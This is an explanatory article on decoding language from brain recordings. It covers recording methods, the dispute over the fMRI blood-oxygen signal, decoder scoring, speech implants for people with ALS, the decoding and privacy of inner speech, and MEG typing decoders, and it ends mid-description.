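# Decoding Thoughts from Brain Activity and Locating Concepts in the Brain: What Neuroimaging Can and Cannot Show

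## What brain recordings measure and how decoding works

Brain decoding means inferring what a person perceives, says, intends or thinks from recordings of their brain. Brain mapping means finding out which parts of the brain take part in a given mental function, such as empathy. The two fields share instruments and many statistical methods.

Decoding research is growing fast. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to recover language from brain recordings, indexes 920 reports and data sets, 511 of them from 2024 or later. The systems range from implants that type out a paralysed person's attempted speech to electrode caps that predict which of five words someone is imagining. In all of them, a sensor picks up a physical trace of neural activity, and a statistical model fitted to earlier examples turns that trace into a guess. News stories tend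 to call these systems mind reading, which overstates what they do.

### What the sensors pick up

When a neuron fires, it sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Between spikes, inputs at its synapses (junctions with other neurons) raise and lower its voltage more slowly. Electrical sensors record a mixture of spikes and these slower changes, and the farther a sensor is from the cells, the more the slower changes dominate the signal.

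Microelectrodes are fine wires or needles that surgeons push into the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. According to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, when a cell near the tip fires, the voltage there jumps by tens to hundreds of microvolts for less than two milliseconds. A contact close enough to one cell can record it with almost no signal from others. One speech implant in the survey by Yang and colleagues has 256 such contacts and samples their voltages 30,000 times a second. All 256 lie in one region, so the implant doesn't record the rest of the brain.

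Electrodes on the surface of the cortex also require surgery, though they do not pierce the tissue. They record activity with millisecond timing and resolve detail finer than a centimetre. But *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* estimates that each contact pools the activity of about 500,000 neurons.

Electroencephalography (EEG) needs no surgery because its electrodes sit on the scalp. They detect voltages that arise when many neurons, lying in parallel, receive input at the same moment and their tiny currents add up. *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia* reports that each electrode integrates over about 10 square centimetres. If the cortex is two to three millimetres thick and holds 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, that area contains 200 to 300 million neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of neural activity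 from outside the skull and, like EEG, tracks changes millisecond by millisecond. *Cross-species neuroscience* reports that MEG matches the spatial resolution of fMRI in the cortex. That is a best case, since researchers have to calculate the source of a field from a model of the head, and closely spaced sensors do not guarantee an accurate location.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by seconds; it does not record electrical activity. It divides the brain into voxels, the smallest volumes the scan resolves. A voxel 2.6 millimetres on a side, a common size in language experiments, has a volume of about 18 cubic millimetres. At a density of about 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, it contains about 1.8 million neurons.

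| Method | Position of the sensor | Detail in time | Detail in space | Neurons behind one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectrodes | Inside the cortex | Under a millisecond | Single cells, within a small area | One to a few, for spikes |
| Surface electrodes | On the cortex | Milliseconds | Under a centimetre | About 500,000 |
| EEG | On the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres | Hundreds of millions |
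| MEG | Around the head | Milliseconds | Millimetres at best | Many millions; no standard figure |
| fMRI | Scanner around the head | Seconds | A few millimetres | About 500,000 to 3 million |

No method in the table is best on every measure. fMRI covers the whole brain in fair spatial detail but is far too slow to follow single words. Microelectrodes record individual spikes, but only in a patch that surgeons have to choose beforehand.

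### The blood-oxygen signal

Most published brain maps come from fMRI, which detects neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, which briefly raises the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin in nearby veins. Synaptic activity also releases chemical messengers, partly through supporting cells called astrocytes, and these widen the local blood vessels. Blood flow then increases by more than oxygen use does. In classic studies of the sensory cortex, the percentage increase in blood flow was two to four times the percentage increase in oxygen use. The extra blood flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, which disturbs the magnetic field and weakens the scanner's signal. The signal therefore rises, peaking four or five seconds after the neural activity.

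The scanner registers an oversupply of oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* reports that the signal follows slow local voltages more closely than it follows spikes. This biases the inference, because a region can appear active when it is receiving and processing input, even if its own output hardly changes. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis, quoted by Bownds (2008) in *Strengths and Limits of fMRI studies on the brain*, wrote that fMRI "is not and will never be a mind reader", though he was equally dismissive of those who called it worthless.

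A more basic doubt is whether the BOLD signal moves in the same direction as oxygen use. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), Epp, Castrillón and colleagues scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic, autobiographical recall, a control task and rest. They measured the BOLD signal, blood flow and the share of oxygen that tissue extracts from the blood. Oxygen use is the product of blood flow, that share and the oxygen content of arterial blood.

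Where the signal rose during arithmetic, the averages fit the textbook account: the signal went up 0.37%, blood flow 6.5% and oxygen use 3.1%. Where the signal fell, blood flow and oxygen use barely changed. But in about 40% of the individual voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. When arithmetic was compared with the control task, this happened in 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. A replication with ten people, using equal voxel sizes for both kinds of measurement, again found 40%. Epp and colleagues propose that tissue in the voxels with opposite changes seems to meet a change in demand mainly by extracting a larger or smaller share of the oxygen already passing through, and less through changes in blood flow.

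Researchers in Hamburg and Berkeley then reanalysed the data in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* and attributed most of the disagreement to noise. The estimate of oxygen use varies much more than the blood-oxygen signal, and in 77.2% of voxels the group showed no statistically significant change in oxygen use. A noisy estimate close to zero has the wrong sign about half the time, so noise alone could make the two measures appear to change in opposite directions in a large share of voxels. One reviewer objected that failing to find a change does not show there was none. Another pointed out that the reanalysis calculated oxygen use differently from the original study, which had chosen its method to keep errors small.

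The dispute is still open, but falls in the blood-oxygen signal look less reliable than rises. When Epp and colleagues restricted their analysis to voxels with significant changes in flow or oxygen use, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the signal in 11–29% of voxels where the signal rose and 68–78% of those where it fell. *Task-evoked deactivations* also reports that glucose use increased in some regions where the signal was flat or falling. A rise is therefore still decent evidence of more neural work, at least when averaged over a region, but a fall is poor evidence of less. This is mainly a problem for mapping, because a decoder can use a signal that moves in the unexpected direction as long as it does so consistently.

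### Encoding models, decoders and patterns

An encoding model takes a stimulus, or a description of its meaning, and predicts the brain activity that the stimulus will evoke. A decoder takes recorded brain activity and estimates what the person perceived, said, intended or thought. Researchers can build a decoder from an encoding model. They propose several candidate sentences, use the encoding model to predict the activity each would evoke, and keep the sentence whose predicted activity is closest to the recording.

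Both kinds of model usually work on multivariate patterns, the joint activity of many voxels or neurons, because these patterns can differ even when average activity does not. For example, a picture of a face might raise one voxel by two units and its neighbour by one, while a picture of a house does the reverse. The average increase is 1.5 units in both cases, so an analysis of the region's average activity would show no difference, but a model that compares the two voxels would classify every picture correctly.

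Decoding tasks vary widely in difficulty and in what the decoder has to produce. In classification, it assigns the recording to one of a few fixed categories, such as speech or silence. In identification, it receives a list of candidates, possibly thousands, and picks or ranks the ones that best fit the recording. In open reconstruction, it has to produce the sentence, sound or image itself without a list. For language, open reconstruction can aim at the exact words or only at the gist.

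Reports do not always make clear which of these took place. Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 system that turned EEG into audible speech. Listeners identified what its developers called intelligible utterances with 91.2% accuracy, but they were choosing among four known two-syllable Mandarin items, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The test does not show whether anyone could have understood the audio without the four options.

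### How to score a decoder

Researchers fit a decoder to training data, for which they have the right answers, and score it on test data they held back. The meaning of the score depends on what they held back, which might be a second recording of a sentence in the training data, a new sentence, a new day, or a new person. These tests can give very different results. One comparison in the survey tested five methods for identifying from EEG which of five words a person was imagining. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The methods scored between 25.7% and 30.2% on people whose data had been used in training, but only between 18.9% and 20.2% on people whose data had been left out.

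That 20% is the chance level, the average score from guessing. A single score above chance is weak evidence that a decoder works. With two options, chance is 50%, but guessing on 20 trials still gets 14 or more right in about one run out of seventeen, which could be reported as an accuracy of at least 70%. A common remedy is to shuffle the answers many times, rescore the decoder each time, and check how often the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one.

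Plain accuracy is also misleading when some answers are more common than others. If 90 of 100 test segments are silence, a decoder that always outputs "silence" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each category. Here those are 100% and 0%, so the decoder scores 50%.

The usual measure for whole sentences is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. If the person meant "I would like some water" and the decoder printed "I would like water now", it dropped one word and added one, so the rate is two in five, or 40%. Character error rate is calculated the same way using letters. Lower is better for both, and because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. One speech synthesis method in the survey reached 105.4%. Neither measure accounts for meaning, so omitting "not" counts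 the same as omitting "the". Semantic similarity scores do account for meaning, but they can be high for a fluent paraphrase that gets a name or a negation wrong.

A decoder can also score well by using a shortcut, meaning information unrelated to brain activity. For example, a speaker's voice can shake the recording equipment and leave a trace of the sound in the neural data. Yang and colleagues examined 22 reports involving audible speech or audible attempts at it, and ten mentioned any check for this. Some tests have also created a shortcut by giving a text decoder the correct preceding words at every step, even after it made a mistake, which makes the next word much easier to guess.

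Real-time decoding has further requirements. The decoder can use only data that have already arrived, whereas an offline analysis can also use later data and may be given the start and end of each sentence. The computation must keep pace with the recording, and the total delay from attempt to output, which is different from the interval between updates, must be short enough for a conversation. One speech implant in home use shows provisional words after an estimated 160–240 milliseconds but then takes a median of about two seconds to settle the final sentence. Faster computers help little with fMRI because the blood takes seconds to respond.

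### What the language model adds

Recordings of speech are ambiguous, and most decoders that produce text resolve the ambiguity with a prior, meaning what the decoder expects before it sees any brain data. A language model, trained on large amounts of text, often supplies it. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine the two:

P(words | brain) ∝ P(brain | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability that the person meant these words, given the recording. The first factor on the right is how probable this recording would be if the person meant those words, which an encoding model can estimate. The second factor is the prior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The full rule also divides by the overall probability of the recording, but the decoder can ignore that number when comparing candidates because it is the same for all of them.

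A decoder may have to choose between two candidate sentences, A and B. If the brain recording is twice as likely under B as under A, but the language model assigns A ten times the probability of B, the combined odds are 10 × ½ = 5 to one for A, so the decoder outputs A.

Without any brain data, the decoder would also have printed A, at odds of ten to one. The recording favoured B but only lowered the probability of A from 91% to 83%. Someone reading the output would see a fluent sentence with no sign that the neural evidence went against it. If the probabilities are accurate, A is still the better bet, and a person who wants to ask for water is well served. But when a person wants to say something unusual, the decoder needs stronger neural evidence to print it. That evidence can build up. Four independent stretches of signal, each favouring B two to one, together favour B sixteen to one.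 Set against the initial ten to one for A, that makes B more likely, at 1.6 to one.

A low word error rate reflects both the brain recording and the language model's prior over likely word sequences. Speech-implant studies often also report the error rate for phonemes, the individual speech sounds, before the language model is applied. Researchers can also test the decoder on noise instead of brain data. If it scores just as well, the text was coming from somewhere other than the brain. If its scores drop sharply, that is weaker evidence of brain decoding than it seems, because the model may fail on noise only for lack of similar training data.

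### Three claims about a place

Suppose a decoder passes all these tests using input from a single brain region. The claim that this region is where the brain keeps what was decoded can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about a region is that information can be decoded from it. Successful decoding on proper test data is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show that a concept is located there. A good enough recording from the retina would reveal which word a reader is looking at, even though the retina doesn't process the word's meaning.

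The claim that the brain uses the decoded information is stronger, and testing it requires an intervention, which changes part of the system by damage, stimulation or editing to see what that part does. *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* reports that applying current to a motion-sensitive area produced the perception of motion. Yang and colleagues cite a comparable case for reading. Activity in part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, distinguishes individual words. Stimulating the tested sites disrupted the perception of words or letters, as did surgically removing tissue in one participant. Unlike decoding alone, stimulation can provide evidence that the brain uses the information, although the results can be ambiguous because current can spread along connections to other regions.

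The third claim is that the place does nothing else. This is a claim about selectivity, the degree to which a region, neuron or pattern responds to one thing and not to others, and supporting it requires testing many other things. The answer also depends on the instrument. In one set of single-neuron recordings from the posterior frontal cortex, the cells selective for heard speech sounds were largely different from those selective during speech planning. A voxel with a million or more neurons would pool both kinds and respond to both tasks. Strict selectivity is therefore hard to establish with fMRI, yet reverse inference, which means inferring a mental state from an active region, relies on something close to it.

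## Implants that turn attempted and inner speech into text

The most accurate speech decoders work on attempted speech, in which the user tries to speak, whether or not they make intelligible sounds. Their users can no longer speak clearly because of a stroke or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which kills the nerve cells that control the muscles. The speech motor cortex, which sends commands to the lips, tongue and larynx, is still active in these people, and an implant can record that activity even though the muscles no longer respond properly.

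Accuracy has risen quickly. According to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man* (2024), the first decoder to work in a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 with a 50-word vocabulary. Two systems from 2023 had vocabularies of 30,000 and 125,000 words but got about one word in four wrong. A group at the University of California, Davis, then reached 97% word accuracy in one man with ALS and has since raised that to over 99%, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS*.

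### From spikes to sentences

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor*, describe the Davis system. Surgeons placed four arrays, each with 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, in the man's left precentral gyrus, the fold of cortex that contains the speech motor area. Software filters out the slow voltage changes and, every 20 milliseconds, calculates two numbers for each of the 256 electrodes, or 512 in all. The first is the number of times the voltage crossed a threshold, a rough count of nearby spikes. The second is the power of the signal in the frequency range of spikes. The software doesn't identify which neuron fired.

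A neural network takes in these numbers and, every 80 milliseconds, outputs a probability for each of the 39 phonemes of American English and for silence. The researchers know which sentence the man was trying to say, but not when he tried to make each sound, because he produces no clear speech to line up with the recording. So they give the network one extra output, a blank. If the most probable outputs over six steps are "k, k, blank, a, t, t", the software merges the repeats and deletes the blank, leaving "k, a, t". Training raises the combined probability of all the output sequences that reduce to the correct phonemes, whatever their timing.

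A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit the phoneme probabilities and are plausible English. The model acts as the prior, which is how uncertain phonemes can become a clean sentence. When the man stops, a larger language model rescores the leading candidates. Even with the newest network, sentences of 20 words or more typically take over five seconds to finalize. A synthetic voice resembling his own before the illness can then read the text aloud.

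Firing rates drift from day to day, which would make a fixed decoder unreliable, so the software learns a separate correction for each day and keeps retraining the decoder in the background while the man talks. It trains on about two-thirds of the new sentences and tests on the rest, keeping an updated decoder only if it does better on the test than the current one. Over 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes more than 19 months after surgery.

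### Nearly two years of home use

The participant, Casey Harrell, was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023. With a head-controlled mouse he could type 6.3 words per minute, and people trained to understand his remaining speech could relay 6.8. At first he could use the implant only when a researcher was there. From day 281 his carers could start it themselves, which took about 20 minutes, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days.

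Card and colleagues logged about 3,800 hours of use at home, during which Harrell produced 183,060 sentences and nearly two million words at an average of 56 words per minute. He kept a full-time job. ALS News Today's *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS* gives a later total of more than 2.7 million words. Harrell is still slower than normal conversation, which runs at about 160 words per minute, but he is eight or nine times faster than he was with the alternatives.

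Harrell rated 92% of his decoded sentences at least mostly correct. That total consists of 53.3% that were fully correct at once, 12.9% that he corrected by hand and 26.1% that were mostly correct. He counted a sentence as mostly correct if about two-thirds of its words were right, and one such sentence read "very decision because you will see so many jokes". Nobody else could check the ratings, since only he knew what he had meant to say.

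The other headline figure, over 99% of words correct, comes from sessions in which he copied sentences from a screen. His sentences at home averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent of each other, 99% word accuracy would leave about 90% of sentences that long without a mistake. The 53% of sentences he reported as correct corresponds to a word accuracy of about 94%, or somewhat less if errors cluster in the same sentences. This rough estimate suggests several times as many errors in free conversation as in the copying test.

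Part of the gap comes from how he was speaking. In the copying test, accuracy exceeded 99% when he tried to speak aloud, at 30.6 words per minute. When he mouthed the words instead, he reached 49.7 words per minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. At home he gradually switched to mouthing because it was less tiring. He also tended to run several sentences together, which makes a perfect result less likely.

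Mouthing still counts as attempted speech, because he moved his face. The decoder in the home study did not have to pick up words that he only thought.

### Direct voice and fully implanted devices

Even an accurate text decoder is awkward in conversation. According to Estado de Minas' *Implantes cerebrais abrem uma nova possibilidade para pacientes com ELA* (2026), users of earlier systems watched their words appear on a screen, and the computer spoke only after they clicked to mark the end of a sentence. By then the other person may have moved on. Text also leaves out intonation, which can turn a statement into a question.

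A second decoder from the Davis group turns neural activity directly into sound, without producing text first. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues introduced it in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), using 256 microelectrodes in a man with ALS, who hears the sound as he tries to speak. In November 2026 the group announced new results, covered in The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). The delay is 10 milliseconds, and a reanalysis raised the intelligibility of the man's words to 94%. A 58-year-old woman with ALS, a trained singer, used an implant to sing a musical scale.

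With a delay that short, the system must produce each sound before the word is complete, so a language model can't go back and replace an unlikely word with a likely one. Intelligible output therefore depends much more on the neural signal than it does in a text decoder. Cynthia Chestek, a biomedical engineer at the University of Michigan who did not take part, told reporters the system was the first one good enough for real communication. But the 94% came from a reanalysis, and outside experts said real-time tests were still needed.

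Harrell's arrays also connect to the computers by wires that pass through his skin, and the equipment fills a cart that can't leave the house. Other groups are working on both problems. At the same conference in November, researchers from Georgia Tech and Emory University presented a portable text decoder that can run on an iPhone, according to Infosalus' *Avances en interfaces cerebro-computadora para pacientes con parálisis* (2026). Two companies are testing speech implants that sit entirely under the skin.

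Neuralink, founded by Elon Musk, was the earlier of the two. The second participant in its speech trial, Kenneth Shock, received his implant in January 2026, according to Τα Νέα's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026). Engineers calibrated it as Shock first voiced sentences, then mouthed them, and finally imagined them without moving. In October the company announced that one participant had reached 75 words per minute within a week, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, as reported in *«Телепатия»* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Neuralink calls its product Telepathy, but the electrodes record from areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords.

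The Texas company Paradromics implanted its first device in June 2026. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the participant as a 68-year-old woman from Michigan with primary lateral sclerosis, a rare disease of the nerve cells that control movement. More than 400 electrodes record from her speech area, and a thin wire under the skin connects them to a wireless transmitter in her chest. The device produced her first freely chosen sentence, "Okay, I have a lot to say," without error, and she later spoke to her grandchildren by phone. The company reported these successes without an overall error rate, so they show that the device can work but not how often. In October the US Food and Drug Administration let Paradromics recruit nationwide. The three hospitals involved plan to enrol up to ten people.

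In a video from the Michigan trial, the participant gives marriage advice by only imagining the words, with her lips still. This suggests that implants may be able to decode more than attempted speech.

### One code for spoken, imagined and heard words

Inner speech means words spoken silently in the head with no attempt to move. Decoding it would spare people with weak muscles the exhausting effort of trying to speak, but an implant could also pick up words its user did not intend to share. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues investigated both possibilities in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), with four people who already had microelectrodes in the motor cortex.

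One was Harrell, known in the trial as T15. T12 was a 68-year-old woman with ALS, and T16 was a 52-year-old woman who had a brainstem stroke 19 years before she enrolled. T17, a 33-year-old man with ALS, depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

The first experiment used seven short words, including "ban", "though" and "were". Participants tried to say them aloud, mouthed them, listened to them and read them silently. They also imagined the words as mouth movements, as the sound of their own voice, and as the sound of someone else's voice. A simple classifier was then tested on identifying the word from half a second of activity, where guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

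In three of the four participants, a classifier using signals from electrodes in one patch near the lower end of the motor strip identified the words above chance under all seven conditions. For T12, it was right 97.9% of the time when she tried to speak aloud and 72.6% when she imagined the movements. For T16, it did better on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%), even though these electrodes were in an area known for producing speech.

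Kunz and colleagues then compared the patterns for the same word in inner and attempted speech. In the part of the motor cortex that controls reaching, preparation and movement can use independent patterns, which would explain how a person plans a movement without making it. Inner and attempted speech might likewise have used unrelated patterns, or they might have shared a single code at different strengths. Suppose that trying to say "ban" changes the activity on three electrodes by +10, +4 and −6. If imagining the word used the same code at half strength, it would change the activity by +5, +2 and −3. The two patterns would correlate perfectly.

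The recordings supported a shared code. Except on one of T17's arrays, the patterns for attempted, imagined, heard and read words were highly correlated, and those for inner speech were smaller. In T12, imagining the movements produced patterns about 52% as large as trying to speak aloud. This weaker activity might not reach the level that triggers movement, which could explain why the mouth stays still. But the data can't rule out a mechanism that blocks the signal further along the path to the muscles.

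Because attempted and inner speech share a code, a device built only for attempted speech can respond to words that the user is imagining. When the team tested decoders trained only on attempted speech on recordings of inner speech, the error rates were better than chance in all three people. The team estimated chance by pairing outputs with the wrong sentences, so beating it shows only that the outputs were related to the right ones. T12's decoder produced so many extra words that her error rate was an outlier.

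### Reading imagined sentences in real time

In the next tests, participants saw a sentence on a screen and said it in their heads at their own pace while the decoder printed its output. The decoder used the pipeline described above, with a recurrent network for the phonemes. It was trained on up to an hour of inner speech, along with older recordings of attempted speech.

With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate was 24% for T12, 14% for Harrell and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, which only Harrell and T16 tried, it ranged from 26% to 54%. The large-vocabulary sessions had only 15, 29 and 25 test sentences, so these estimates are imprecise. For the 54% result, the plausible range is about 43% to 65%.

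Even the best of these results is much worse than the error rate of under 1% in Harrell's later copying tests, though those used a newer network and much more data. In a fairer comparison, with the same sentences and the same amount of training for both kinds of speech, attempted speech was decoded more accurately for Harrell and T16, and about equally well for T12. The participants still preferred inner speech because it took less effort and looked more natural. They had some freedom in how they imagined speaking. For the large vocabulary, Harrell imagined moving his mouth and hearing a well-known actor's voice come out.

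All of this was cooperative. The participants knew which sentence to imagine, had practised, and wanted the decoder to succeed.

### Inner speech without instructions

Private inner speech might look quite different from a sentence imagined on cue. To test this, Kunz and colleagues needed tasks that would lead people to talk to themselves without being told to, and a way to know what the words would be.

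In the first task, T12 saw a sequence of three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember it and then reproduce it with a joystick. Many people would silently repeat the directions to remember them. The researchers trained classifiers to tell apart sequences that differed in one position, using two seconds of brain activity from before she was allowed to move. With activity from the speech patch, the classifiers decoded all three positions above the chance level of 50%.

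Two control tasks tested whether the classifiers had picked up her plan to move her hand. In one she saw a single arrow, which hardly needs rehearsing. In the other she copied a drawing of three connected lines, which she could do from a mental picture. Both required hand movements in the same directions, but decoding from the speech patch was no longer above chance. Poor recordings are unlikely to explain this, because a neighbouring array that responds to hand movements performed about equally well in all three tasks.

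The team then asked T12 to memorise arrows either in words or as an image. Decoding was more accurate at every position when she was asked to use words. Classifiers trained on her attempts to say the directions aloud also performed above chance while she was memorising in words. Together, these results are good evidence that the signal came from silently rehearsed words. The effect was weaker in T16. Only the first arrow could be decoded, and only after the cue to move. Accuracy for that arrow was 61% when she was told to rehearse in words.

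In a second task, Harrell and T16 looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted one kind, such as the red triangles, of which there were between 10 and 20. The researchers did not tell them to count in words. An ordinary language model would have produced an orderly count even from poor data, because it rates "five" as very likely after "three, four". The researchers instead used one that contained only the numbers from one to twenty and gave every order the same probability.

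The decoded numbers still rose during a trial, by an average of 0.48 per position for Harrell and 0.33 for T16. A perfect transcript of someone counting would rise by one each time. The same analysis of imagined sentences showed no such trend, so the method doesn't produce rising numbers by itself. But the restricted vocabulary helped a great deal. With the normal 125,000-word decoder, the output contained an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for Harrell and 2.0 for T16, although they had at least ten shapes to count. That was more than in the decoded sentences, but far too few to follow the count.

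The third test came closest to mind reading in the popular sense. Without being told how to think, the two participants responded to prompts about words, such as a favourite film quotation, and about their own lives, such as a daily routine. They also responded to prompts to clear their minds.

| Average number of words decoded | Verbal prompts | Prompts about their own lives | "Clear your mind" |
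|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell (T15) | 22.3 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| T16 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.6 |

The verbal prompts produced significantly more words than the instruction to clear the mind, which fits the idea that people were reciting something to themselves. Most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The team withheld it, partly for privacy and partly because nobody could tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking. The decoder also printed around five words when people were trying to think of nothing (last column of the table), so its output doesn't establish that anyone was thinking those words.

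### Keeping inner speech private

If the neural activity for inner and attempted speech differed only in strength, a decoder might not reliably distinguish strong inner speech from a weak attempt to speak. The first experiment could not show whether they also differed in other ways, because participants did each kind of speech in a separate block of trials and firing rates drift between blocks. Kunz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with attempted and inner speech in random order.

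This revealed a second difference. As well as making the pattern for each word larger, trying to speak shifted the activity for all seven words in a common direction. The researchers call this the motor-intent dimension. To find it, they averaged the activity over all attempted words and over all imagined words and took the line between the two averages:

v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

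Each c lists the average value of every neural measurement, and dividing the difference by its length leaves only its direction, v. The position of a new recording x along this direction, x·v, indicates how much the recording resembles an attempt to speak.

The shift was about as large as the differences between words, and larger in Harrell. It was also present in T17, who makes no visible speech movement when attempting or imagining speech. To test what the dimension contributed, the team removed it by subtracting (x·v)v from every recording. Classifiers then identified words about as well as before, but more often confused attempting a word with imagining it. The removed signal therefore mainly reflected whether the person was trying to speak and carried little information about the word. Some difference between trying and imagining remained, possibly because imagined words produce smaller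 patterns.

A decoder can learn to use these differences to ignore inner speech. The team trained one version to output phonemes for attempted sentences and "silence" for imagined ones. It decoded attempted speech about as well as before and produced almost nothing for inner speech. The test used stored recordings and imagined sentences from the same small vocabulary, so nobody yet knows how well the decoder would suppress stray thoughts over a day of live use. This training may not always be necessary. Kunz and colleagues note that an earlier system for attempted speech rarely responded at the wrong time without it.

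That approach doesn't help someone who wants to communicate by inner speech. For these users, the researchers tried a decoder that stays locked, printing nothing, until it detects an imagined keyword. They chose "chittychittybangbang" because it is phonetically complex and unlikely to come up by accident. T12 imagined 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword and once without, and the system correctly unlocked or stayed locked in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%). Once unlocked, it was much less accurate, with a word error rate of 43% on a 50-word vocabulary.

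The test was also short and orderly. T12 always had a cue, and half the trials began with the keyword, which the language model was set up to expect. A person wearing the device all day would produce many hours of unprompted inner speech, so even a low rate of false unlocking could cause many accidental unlocks.

A more basic limit is that the computer has to decode continuously to detect the keyword, even while the lock blocks the output. The lock can keep a user from blurting something out, but it can't protect them from whoever controls the computer, who could remove the lock or analyse the stored recordings later. Harrell's home system has a privacy mode that stops the saving of data, which addresses a part of the problem that the lock doesn't. The problem is becoming more pressing as companies make decoders that start by themselves. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*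 (2026) reports that Neuralink has built a function that detects when a user is trying to speak, so that they no longer need to press a button. This is convenient for a paralysed person, but it relies on the software to determine what they meant to say.

### Verbal rehearsal and other kinds of thought

These experiments show that decoders can read some silently rehearsed words from the speech motor cortex. They can also read imagined sentences, with many errors, when the person cooperates, and fragments of counting and memorising when the person does these tasks without being told to use inner speech. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

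A decoder also estimates which word is active, not what the person thinks or believes about it. Hearing, reading and imagining a word produce similar patterns, so the word might have come from a radio in the room. Even if it came from the person, they might have been rehearsing a lie, a song lyric or someone else's opinion.

Successful decoding also doesn't show that this patch of cortex is where verbal thinking happens. Surgeons placed Harrell's arrays for speech, but the arrays also let him steer a cursor and click by imagining hand movements. Signals for speaking, listening, reading and moving a hand all appear within a few centimetres of cortex. Electrodes elsewhere may pick up other stages of language processing. Adeen Flinker, a neuroscientist at New York University, told reporters that a *Science* study from November 2026 had found a comprehension area that also helps to prepare words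 for speech, which could be another target for decoders.

Nobody in these studies tried to decode thought that isn't in words. A phoneme decoder could not have done it, because it can output only phonemes or silence, even when a person is remembering a face or feeling dread. People also differ in how much they talk to themselves, and researchers disagree about how much thinking depends on language. T12's arrow task is a small example of what a speech decoder can miss. She remembered every sequence correctly whether she used words or a mental image, but the directions were harder to decode from her speech cortex when she used the image.

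## Typed and heard words decoded from outside the skull

Decoders that work from outside the skull avoid the risks of brain surgery, such as bleeding and infection, but receive weaker, more blurred signals than implants. Much of the recent progress comes from studies of healthy volunteers typing sentences or listening to speech. Scores have improved quickly, though some of the improvement in decoding heard words turned out to be unrelated to brain activity.

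### Typing from memory

The best-known typing decoder is Brain2Qwerty, which Meta developed with a research centre in the Basque Country. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Thirty-five skilled typists read a Spanish sentence on a screen one word at a time, waited a second and a half, and typed it from memory. They couldn't see what they were typing. Twenty typed in an MEG scanner and 20 wore EEG caps (five did both). Each session lasted a little under an hour.

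The decoder takes a half-second window of signal around each keystroke. A convolutional network, which detects short patterns across the sensors, turns each window into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, then processes all the windows in the sentence together and estimates which of 29 keys the person meant to press each time. A small language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia corrects the resulting text, using the probability of each character given the few before it.

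The average character error rate was 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG in the version published in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The rates in the 2025 preprint were slightly higher, at 32% and 67%. With EEG, the output was rarely comprehensible. With MEG, the decoder produced some sentences perfectly even when the participant had mistyped them. One participant, whose right hand seems to have rested one key too far to the left, typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the decoder produced the intended "El beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks).

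Lévy and colleagues kept every test sentence out of the training data for all participants, and kept close variants of a sentence together in either the training set or the test set. But the experiment used only 128 different sentences, so a test set of 10% contains about 13. Words that never appeared in training had a character error rate of 68%. The decoder also needed the exact time of every keystroke and couldn't start its final output until the sentence was over.

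### Ten hours per person

The second version, *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (June 2026), does not use the keystroke times. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people with MEG for ten hours each while they typed about 22,000 sentences in total. This time the sentences were in English, and participants heard them before typing.

*Text Without Typing*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains the three stages:

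- At the character stage, an encoder converts the continuous signal into a string of letters and spaces.
- At the word stage, a second network groups the encoder's internal numbers into words, using the predicted spaces, and averages them. It learns to bring each average close to the correct word's embedding, a list of numbers with which a language model represents a word. Words used in similar ways have similar embeddings.
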